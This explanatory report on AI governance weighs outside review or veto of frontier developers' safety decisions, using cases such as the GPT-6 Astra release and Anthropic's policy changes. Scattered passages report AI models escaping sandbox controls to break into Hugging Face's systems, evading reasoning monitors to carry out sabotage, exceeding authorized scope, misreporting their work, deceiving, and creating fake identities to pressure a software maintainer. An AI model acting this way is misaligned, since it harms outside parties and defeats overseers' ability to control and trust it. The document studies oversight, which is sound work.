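# Whether outside parties should be able to review or veto AI developers' safety decisions

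## Who decides today whether a frontier AI model is safe to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models write software, do research and talk with the public, and some of the same abilities would help a person attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. A model can also go beyond its task and cause harm that nobody asked for. So before a new model goes into use, someone has to judge how dangerous it is and whether its safeguards are good enough.

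At present, the company that built a frontier AI model, and hopes to earn money from it, normally decides whether it is safe to release. Outside organizations test some models, and a few laws require developers to document and publish certain information.

### Safety frameworks

Developers mostly follow rules they wrote themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more later made the same promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

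Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are descriptions, written in advance, of abilities that would make a model seriously more dangerous. The most common ones concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level introduces a new kind of threat, and the company must have safeguards in place during development. In biology, for instance, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

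The frameworks differ a good deal. Nine of the twelve that METR compared include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave it more flexibility. When a threshold is qualitative, people have to make a threshold decision, judging whether a given set of test results crosses it.

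California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind. Developers still choose most of the content, since the statute requires them to describe their own approach to matters such as thresholds. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to that document, the older Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework in the case that follows.

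### One model, from first tests to release

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its path to release shows the usual order of steps and how much judgement each one takes.

OpenAI first ran internal evaluations of Astra's capabilities. In early August, it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the further results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test,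 Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

OpenAI then had to decide whether Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. On 1 September the company announced that Astra was Critical, its first model to receive that label. The evidence looks strong, but the threshold doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI decided what the word meant.

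OpenAI had to choose safeguards against both criminal use of Astra and unauthorized action by the model itself. To counter criminal use, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against unauthorized action, the company added automated monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

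The last step was the deployment decision, the judgement that a model may go into use. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it concluded that Astra's did. The evidence was mixed. Astra respected security restrictions more reliably than its predecessor, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without detection. OpenAI gave more weight to the good behaviour in ordinary tests and released the model. Another reviewer with the same results might have agreed or might have asked for another month's work on monitoring, and the framework does not settle which would be right.

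### Use inside the company

A developer's employees use a new model before the public does. In November 2026 OpenAI published how it handles models at three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model in the research stage stays in an isolated environment. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this step as a major change in risk. It introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation for Astra and similar models, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and must be passed before staff may use the model.

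Harm can come even earlier. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reported that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. OpenAI afterwards halted some of its frontier training for two weeks. It halted training again from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot.

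An outsider with a say only over public releases would have had none over the model that attacked Hugging Face. Any arrangement for outside review therefore has to specify when the review begins. The deployment decision covers use by employees as well as customers, and some of the most consequential decisions, such as whether to restart a training run, are made before either group uses the model.

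### Who signs off

At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

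Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first version, and the current versions also provide for written risk reports and a procedure for external review. Arrangements at other companies vary, and some are only intentions. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison address accountability, whether through a board, an internal committee or a third party. Companies generally make the final decision on a release themselves.

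### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for reliably staying within the scope of what users had authorized or for accurately reporting the work it had done. Jain also described what the company saw as high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

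OpenAI held back a flagship product shortly before its annual developer conference, based on its own tests. This is good evidence for leaving release decisions with developers. The people who made the decision knew the model better than any outsider could have, and they did not need to share any confidential files to make it.

It is also only one decision, and a cautious one. OpenAI set the bar, ran the tests and judged the result, so outsiders would have had difficulty noticing if it had lowered the bar a little. In remarks reported in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Jain also said that development had to be safe inside the company too, but that the company had "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. Her remarks leave open whether employees could keep using a model withheld from customers.

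Developers do not always agree on when to be cautious. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Each company made its own decision, and both may have been right about their own models.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

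According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy set out the protections required at each level of capability. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

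Anthropic publicly cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as its reasons for the change, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to binding the company in advance, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Additions in the new version included risk reports and external review of them. Many outside observers still concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some decided that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

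The company has a serious argument that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, a less careful one may still release the dangerous model. But if that is right, it counts against relying on voluntary promises, because the pressure to break a promise to stop is greatest when the company has the most to lose by stopping.

A developer can decide on its own to tighten or loosen its safety framework. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July of that year. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and while it was adding safeguards. Frequent revision isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the science changes quickly and a rewrite can make the rules stricter. But a law that requires a company to follow its own framework places only limited constraints on the company if it can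 amend that framework.

### Who else might have a say

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slower progress and for third parties to confirm that companies had spent enough time on safety. On 29 September, technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes external assessment and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. *The AI control gap* (Vellante, 2026) calls these commitments a good starting point but notes that the accord creates no public authority with guaranteed access or the power to penalize.

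An outside reviewer is any person or body, private or public, that examines safety decisions and is not under the developer's management. The candidates are quite different from one another:

- Evaluators, such as METR, test models and the safeguards around them. Some now work inside developers with access close to an employee's.
- Auditors check whether a company has done what its framework or the law requires.
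- Trusts hold some power over the company itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects some of its directors.
- Expert committees bring together specialists to judge the evidence on a particular model, much as medical regulators ask panels of doctors about a new drug.
- Industry bodies write rules for their members and can punish those who break them.
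- Governments can test models through bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and could go as far as blocking a model by law.

The question is whether outside parties should share or take over the threshold decision or the deployment decision. A review can be advisory, meaning the developer may lawfully ignore its conclusion, or binding, meaning the developer must follow it or face an enforceable consequence. The strongest form of outside control is a veto, which is the power to stop a deployment the developer wants to make.

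Proposals for outside review usually meet four objections. The first is secrecy, because a reviewer needs to see valuable and dangerous information, and each extra person who sees it could leak it. The second is speed, because a review takes time, and a few weeks can matter both to the company and to users who would benefit from the model. The third is liability, because it is unclear who should be responsible if a model causes harm after an outsider has approved it. The fourth is competence, because many of the people who understand these models best already work for the companies that make them.

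## Choosing how much authority to hand over, from advice to veto

These objections matter more when the outsider has more power. An adviser who reads a summary and writes a letter delays nothing and has few secrets to leak. A reviewer whose approval the company needs can hold up a product worth billions of dollars, and has to see enough evidence to justify doing so. An arrangement can give the outsider any of several degrees of authority.

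### Six degrees of authority

Consultation gives outsiders the least authority. Google DeepMind's framework commits the company to analysing the risk when a model reaches an alert threshold, with help from outside experts "as needed". Outsiders cannot force any action under such a clause, and the company can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 10% for third-party vetting of its methods. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, *How to design an AI ethics board*, 2023). *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies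 specify in advance the conditions under which they must consult.

A stronger version requires the company to answer the advice publicly and explain why if it rejects a warning. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers record every consequential decision before acting on it, including who objected, what they said and who decided. The public would see a summary naming anyone who overrode a warning. An executive may think harder under those conditions. But the company can still write only that it weighed the concerns carefully, and readers who have not seen the evidence cannot tell whether it did.

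A reviewer with the right to publish its findings can decide how to word them. METR used such a right when it assessed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and that a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. The review made these criticisms public, but it could not stop Anthropic from disagreeing and carrying on. A company can also weaken the right beforehand by limiting what the reviewer sees or how much time it has. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite reports of developers doing both. They add that tensions over publication have already arisen around the evaluators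 whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September to embed.

An outsider with the power to delay can affect when a model is released. Homewood and colleagues consider this power for compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. A company that fails the review could carry on regardless, hold off on certain actions until it complies in key areas, or hold off until it complies everywhere. Those actions could include training, internal use, public release and publishing a model's weights, the files that make up the trained model. Even the paper's most demanding package requires the company to wait only until it complies in key areas. The company would define those areas itself and might act only on findings it agreed with, so it would have many ways to avoid a delay. It might also rush through a poor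 fix to end the delay sooner. Once a delay expires, the company can release the model even if the reviewer still objects.

When release requires approval, the company has to persuade the reviewer first. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that US law should work this way for frontier models, as it does for medicines and nuclear technology. He wants each decision to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible, and he would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. A company could try to avoid such a rule by keeping a model for internal use, launching it abroad or presenting it as a small update to an approved one. Kalkar and colleagues would prevent the last of these by tying each finding to one version of a system. The drawback is that each update would need a new review, and they put the average interval between model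 releases at leading developers at about two months.

The last power is to order a developer to withdraw a model already in use. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can do little to evade such an order. If it has published the weights, though, nobody can recall the copies, and in either case the order cannot undo harm already done.

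These powers work better together. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, bank supervisors start with a question, then move to a warning and then an order, and they use the mild steps about a thousand times as often as the strongest. Banks take the questions seriously because they know what could follow. But a supervisor also has to be willing to use its strongest power. The Swiss regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used that power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

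### What makes a veto weak or strong

Two reviewers can both hold a veto on paper and have very different amounts of power. Five features account for most of the difference.

The first choice is which decisions the outside party's authority covers. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor stop training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. A veto over public releases alone would not cover cases like the Hugging Face breach. A company could also agree to many triggers but set each one so high that no model ever reaches it.

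The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed, as it was for GPT-6 Astra, which behaved well in ordinary tasks but could sometimes evade its monitors. A reviewer who had to prove that Astra was dangerous would probably have had to let it through, but could reasonably have held it back if OpenAI had needed to prove that it was safe. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that reviewers be free to report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

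The default is what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond by the deadline. If the default is to release the model, an overworked reviewer can lose its veto by missing the deadline.

An override lets someone at the company set the veto aside. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a contract that lets a company's directors overrule its ethics board by matching its voting majority. If two-thirds of the ethics board voted to block a model, two-thirds of the directors could release it. Directors under commercial pressure might reach that majority quite often. Rosenbacke and colleagues would at least require the company to publish each override with a name and a reason.

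A company may be able to take back a veto it has granted. If it can dismiss the reviewer, stop the funding or end the contract, the veto is weakest when a great deal of money depends on a release, which is the situation it exists for. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

### Company ethics boards

A company sets up an ethics board to promote its own ethical conduct. The board might advise the directors, oversee model releases, help assess risks or hear from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues compare two designs. An internal board consists of employees, who know the company well and can get information easily, but senior managers can disband it and nobody can enforce its decisions. An external board is a separate legal body whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding.

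Even if a board's decisions are binding, the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores them is liability for breach of contract, perhaps with an agreed penalty. A developer that expected a release to earn much more than the penalty could pay it and go ahead. Schuett and colleagues also expect many companies to refuse such a board because it would reduce their power. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts.

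Procedural details matter more than they seem to. A board that needs a very large majority or high attendance to act will tend to do nothing. If only the company can call a meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency. Members also need time. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, and none of the external boards in the paper seemed to require full-time work. A part-time board might have enough time to advise on general policy. Unless it has its own staff or can hire testers, though, it is poorly suited to holding a veto over frontier models, which can arrive every couple of months with a large body of test results.

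Choosing the members can go wrong too. Google shut down an external advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over two of the members. Schuett and colleagues still see value in ethics boards as an extra layer of defence where the stakes are high, but warn against treating them as a complete solution.

### The case for outside authority

A developer collects the revenue from a release, while other people would suffer much of the harm if the model proved dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and the company will need income to meet them. This doesn't show that any particular safety decision was wrong, and OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The main worry is close calls, where honest people can lean towards the answer that suits their employer.

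Competition adds to the pressure to take risks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take, as Schuett and colleagues note. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. *After Mythos*, a brief from the advocacy group ARI, commends that restraint but warns policymakers not to assume that other developers will do the same when they reach similar capabilities.

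*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure. The paper is about military uses of AI, but the mechanism is general. Each organization chooses a level of restraint r between 0 and 1, and its payoff is 0.8(1 − r)R + 0.3r − 0.6r², where R is the average restraint of its competitors. The first term is the advantage from being less careful than others, the second is the prestige from being careful, and the third is the burden of restraint. If every organization picks its best response, they all end up at r = 0.15. The model assumes that a veto raises restraint to whatever level the holder enforces, so it explains why voluntary restraint can be low but doesn't show that a veto would work in practice.

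A company that accepts a veto on its own could have to stop while its rivals carry on, which is the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that powers to stop training and release take effect only once a set number of developers have signed up, much as some treaties do.

Developers can also rewrite their own frameworks, which leaves outsiders relying on trust, as thezvi points out about Anthropic's. To address this, an outsider could hold a narrower power, a veto over changes that weaken a framework, with no say over individual releases. The veto would not delay products that met the existing rules, and a company that wanted to weaken its framework would have to convince someone who did not work for it.

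### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

When two parties have to approve a model, each may rely on the other to assess its risks. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company's own teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to do it. Homewood and colleagues see a similar danger that accountability will become unclear when several outside firms share a review. Sahoo and colleagues, by contrast, believe that responsibility is already diffuse when many people can raise concerns but nobody can stop the project, and that a veto would concentrate it. Either could happen, depending largely on whether the developer still has to answer for a model after an outsider has approved it.

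An outsider may also make worse decisions. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), the developer knows the model best and can respond before a dangerous capability spreads, but it often does not know the local laws, contracts and circumstances in which a customer will use the model. A distant reviewer may know even less about them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, values outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work (*Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025).

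Kalkar and colleagues favour independent evaluation but would not let evaluators decide. They call findings "evidence, not verdicts" and want regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to act on them. They argue that risk depends on use, so the same model may need an independent check for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. This division of roles works well for harms that a buyer can avoid, since a hospital can read a critical report and choose another product. But the same report may attract someone who wants a model's help to make a weapon, so for the gravest dangers somebody has to decide before release whether to release the model. That still requires a veto, but regulators could hold it and use the evaluators' evidence.

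The third objection is that while a reviewer holds back a safe model, people go without its help in research, programming and fixing software flaws. Sexton, who supports mandatory approval, admits that developers ship models every few months while agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. He also fears that a government could use the power for reasons unrelated to safety. The June order had just cut Anthropic off from its own market. The company objected to how the government had used its power, but still said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

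### When a veto is worth its mistakes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments interact. Suppose a developer has judged a model safe. Let p be the chance that this judgment is wrong, say 2%, s the chance that the reviewer catches an unsafe model, say 60%, and f the chance that the reviewer blocks a safe one, say 10%.

Suppose a developer thinks 1,000 models are safe, but 20 of them are unsafe. The reviewer stops 12 of the unsafe models and wrongly blocks 98 of the 980 safe ones. The veto is worthwhile if stopping one unsafe model averts more than 98/12, or about 8, times as much harm as one wrong block costs. If a wrong block cost $500 million, the break-even harm would be about $4 billion. In general, the harm has to exceed the cost by a factor of (1 − p)f / (ps), where p is the share of models that are unsafe, s is the share of unsafe models the reviewer stops, and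 f is the share of safe models the reviewer wrongly blocks.

Much depends on the reviewer's skill, s, which measures how often the reviewer catches something the developer missed, because the developer has already tested the model. A reviewer who runs the same tests and trained in the same teams might be very capable and still miss the same things. If s falls to 10%, the reviewer stops only 2 unsafe models and still blocks 98 safe ones, and the ratio rises to 49. The reviewer is then blocking safe and unsafe models at the same rate, so blocking 10% of models at random would work equally well. Any harm large enough to justify such a veto would also justify blocking every model.

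| Chance the model is unsafe (p) | Chance of catching it (s) | Chance of a wrong block (f) | Harm must exceed the cost of a wrong block by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 10% | 8 times |
| 2% | 10% | 10% | 49 times |
| 2% | 60% | 2% | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 3 times |
| 0.2% | 60% | 10% | 83 times |

The arguments for outside authority are mostly reasons to think that p is high. If commercial pressure leads developers to approve more unsafe models and p is 5%, the veto is worthwhile at a ratio of 3. The objection about poor information is a reason to expect a low s and a high f. A very careful developer, with p at 0.2%, has a good case for keeping the decision, though outsiders would have trouble confirming how careful it is.

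Diffused responsibility changes p. Without a veto, 20 unsafe models in 1,000 reach the public, and with the better reviewer only 8 do. But if the developer relaxes because someone else is checking, and the number of unsafe models it approves rises from 20 to 50, then 20 reach the public again. With the weaker reviewer, a rise from 20 to about 22 is enough to cancel the safety gain, so a poor reviewer could easily leave the public less safe than no reviewer. Expecting a review can also make a developer more careful. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit.

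The calculation leaves out several other things. Review delays even the models it approves, and if the delay is 5% as bad as a wrong block for each of the 1,000 models, the ratio rises from 8 to 12. A rival might also release a similar model anyway. If that happened half the time and caused the same harm, the ratio would double from 8 to 16. Harms also vary enormously in size, and the worst cannot be undone, whereas a company can usually release a blocked model later. The company bears much of the loss from a wrong block while the public gets most of the protection, so a veto could be good for society even if no developer would volunteer for it.

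The loss from a mistake also depends on how much authority the reviewer has. If a short delay causes a quarter of the loss of a full block, and gives the developer enough time to fix whatever the reviewer finds, the break-even harm also falls by three-quarters. A reviewer with a modest record might therefore deserve the power to delay a release for a few weeks, but not to stop it indefinitely.

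## What outside evaluators can and cannot do now

METR and the other private evaluators that work with frontier developers test models, read internal documents and publish some of what they find. They cannot delay a release. Their arrangements otherwise differ considerably, and four questions help to judge them: what the evaluator sees, what it may publish, what it can stop, and who can end the arrangement.

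An evaluator's access, freedom to publish and independence from the company each matter less without the others. An evaluator who sees everything but may publish nothing can only try to persuade the company in private. Freedom to publish does little good if the evaluator has seen only a polished summary. And if the company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, the evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism.

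### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger assessment by outsiders. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that Anthropic had given the team's six members company hardware and a workspace, and that they could use its tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessment team.

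Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Giving them internal accounts could help a lot, because they could then look for results that aren't in the summary and ask the person who ran a test what happened. Without that access, they depend on the company to choose which documents to send.

METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could not hide that it had redacted something, because METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

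The six evaluators cannot veto Anthropic's decisions. If they concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, they could argue with the staff responsible and later publish their reasons, but Anthropic's executives and board would still make the decision.

Anthropic could also end the arrangement, since it supplies the accounts, the computers and the desks. Doing so would hurt its reputation, probably most if METR had just published something critical. That risk gives METR some protection, but only while people are paying attention.

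### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is a first example of what close access can produce. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. A large effect would mean that dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than anyone had planned for, and that reviewers would have less time for each model.

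According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work on the estimate ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

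About nine of the eleven weeks came before the 15 October announcement. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment therefore gives only a rough idea of what the embedded team could do with more time.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR calculated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Other analyses gave quite different answers.

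| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR suggested two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

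A company could speed up without help from AI by buying more chips. METR checked for this and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but researchers at the company described early signs that it might soon. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

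The estimate has several weaknesses. Benchmarks contain tasks with clear answers, and a model can improve quickly at those without improving as much at messier work. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on many benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent speedup. Because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

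METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic cancelled the check midway, perhaps for good reason, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have given outsiders some idea of whether the company's use of computing power matched its promises, but the company could cancel it without ending the wider arrangement. METR was at least free to report the cancellation.

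### What Anthropic's August risk report left out

Anthropic writes risk reports in two versions, a public one and a fuller private one that METR read. In the public version of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup of more than twofold seemed plausible.

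METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", though both are accurate. Readers of the public version could easily have assumed 1.3 or 1.5, and they had no way to learn that the company itself was unsure whether the figure was above or below two. Only someone with both versions could find this kind of understatement.

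In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A well-informed outsider therefore thought Anthropic could have been wrong about one of the threshold decisions that outsiders might someday share.

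In its review of the February report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Six months later, METR estimated that such a speed-up was under way.

On 10 November, five days after METR's review appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but Anthropic's own private report had already come close to the same conclusion, and its duty to inform investors may have mattered as much. By explaining the decision this way, Anthropic also avoided conceding that METR was right about the July models.

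### Accenture as an evaluator

Anthropic has named two other evaluators: SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic is in early discussions with several more organizations, including Hugging Face.

Consultants could be good at part of this work because they often check whether a client's procedures operate as the client describes them, such as whether a safety test took place before the decision that relied on it, or whether anyone fixed a problem found by an earlier test. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities or whether a test was too easy takes different skills. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include this latter expertise.

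The criteria also include independence, meaning that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group built around Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture is big enough to do without Anthropic's business, so it may well meet the criterion as written. But it earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt its own sales.

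Freedom to publish therefore matters more for Accenture than for METR. Consultants normally report to the client in confidence, and a confidential report by a business partner would give the public almost no reassurance. If Accenture published its methods and the problems it found, the commercial tie would be less worrying, because others could judge the work. Either way, Anthropic still makes the deployment decision and can choose a different firm next time.

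### Testing by UK AISI and at OpenAI

Pre-release testing is an older and narrower form of outside access. A developer lets an evaluator test a model before the public can use it, and receives the results in time to act on them. In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way, with the developers' agreement. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their releases in 2026.

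A government institute has some advantages over a nonprofit. It can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and a developer would be more embarrassed to turn it away. But the British government set up UK AISI to test and advise, not to license models. A developer that receives a worrying result can add safeguards, postpone the release or carry on. The tests also cover the model, not the company, so they may reveal little about how staff use the model internally or how managers reached their decision.

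Evaluators can cause problems of their own. Bot Mutiny reported that during one UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. An outsider who tests dangerous models needs safeguards as good as the developer's, and someone has to check those safeguards too.

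OpenAI, like Anthropic, agreed in September 2026 to embed evaluators, and it has already given outsiders fairly deep access on particular topics. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported in October that a three-week exercise had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. METR has not verified the fixes that OpenAI says it has made. Short visits like this can produce valuable findings, but they let the company choose the topic and dates, and no outsider is present when the next model arrives. OpenAI's plan would improve on these visits if the evaluators could stay, choose some of their own questions and publish the answers.

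Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes a pilot project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, including their written reasoning, and review non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control.

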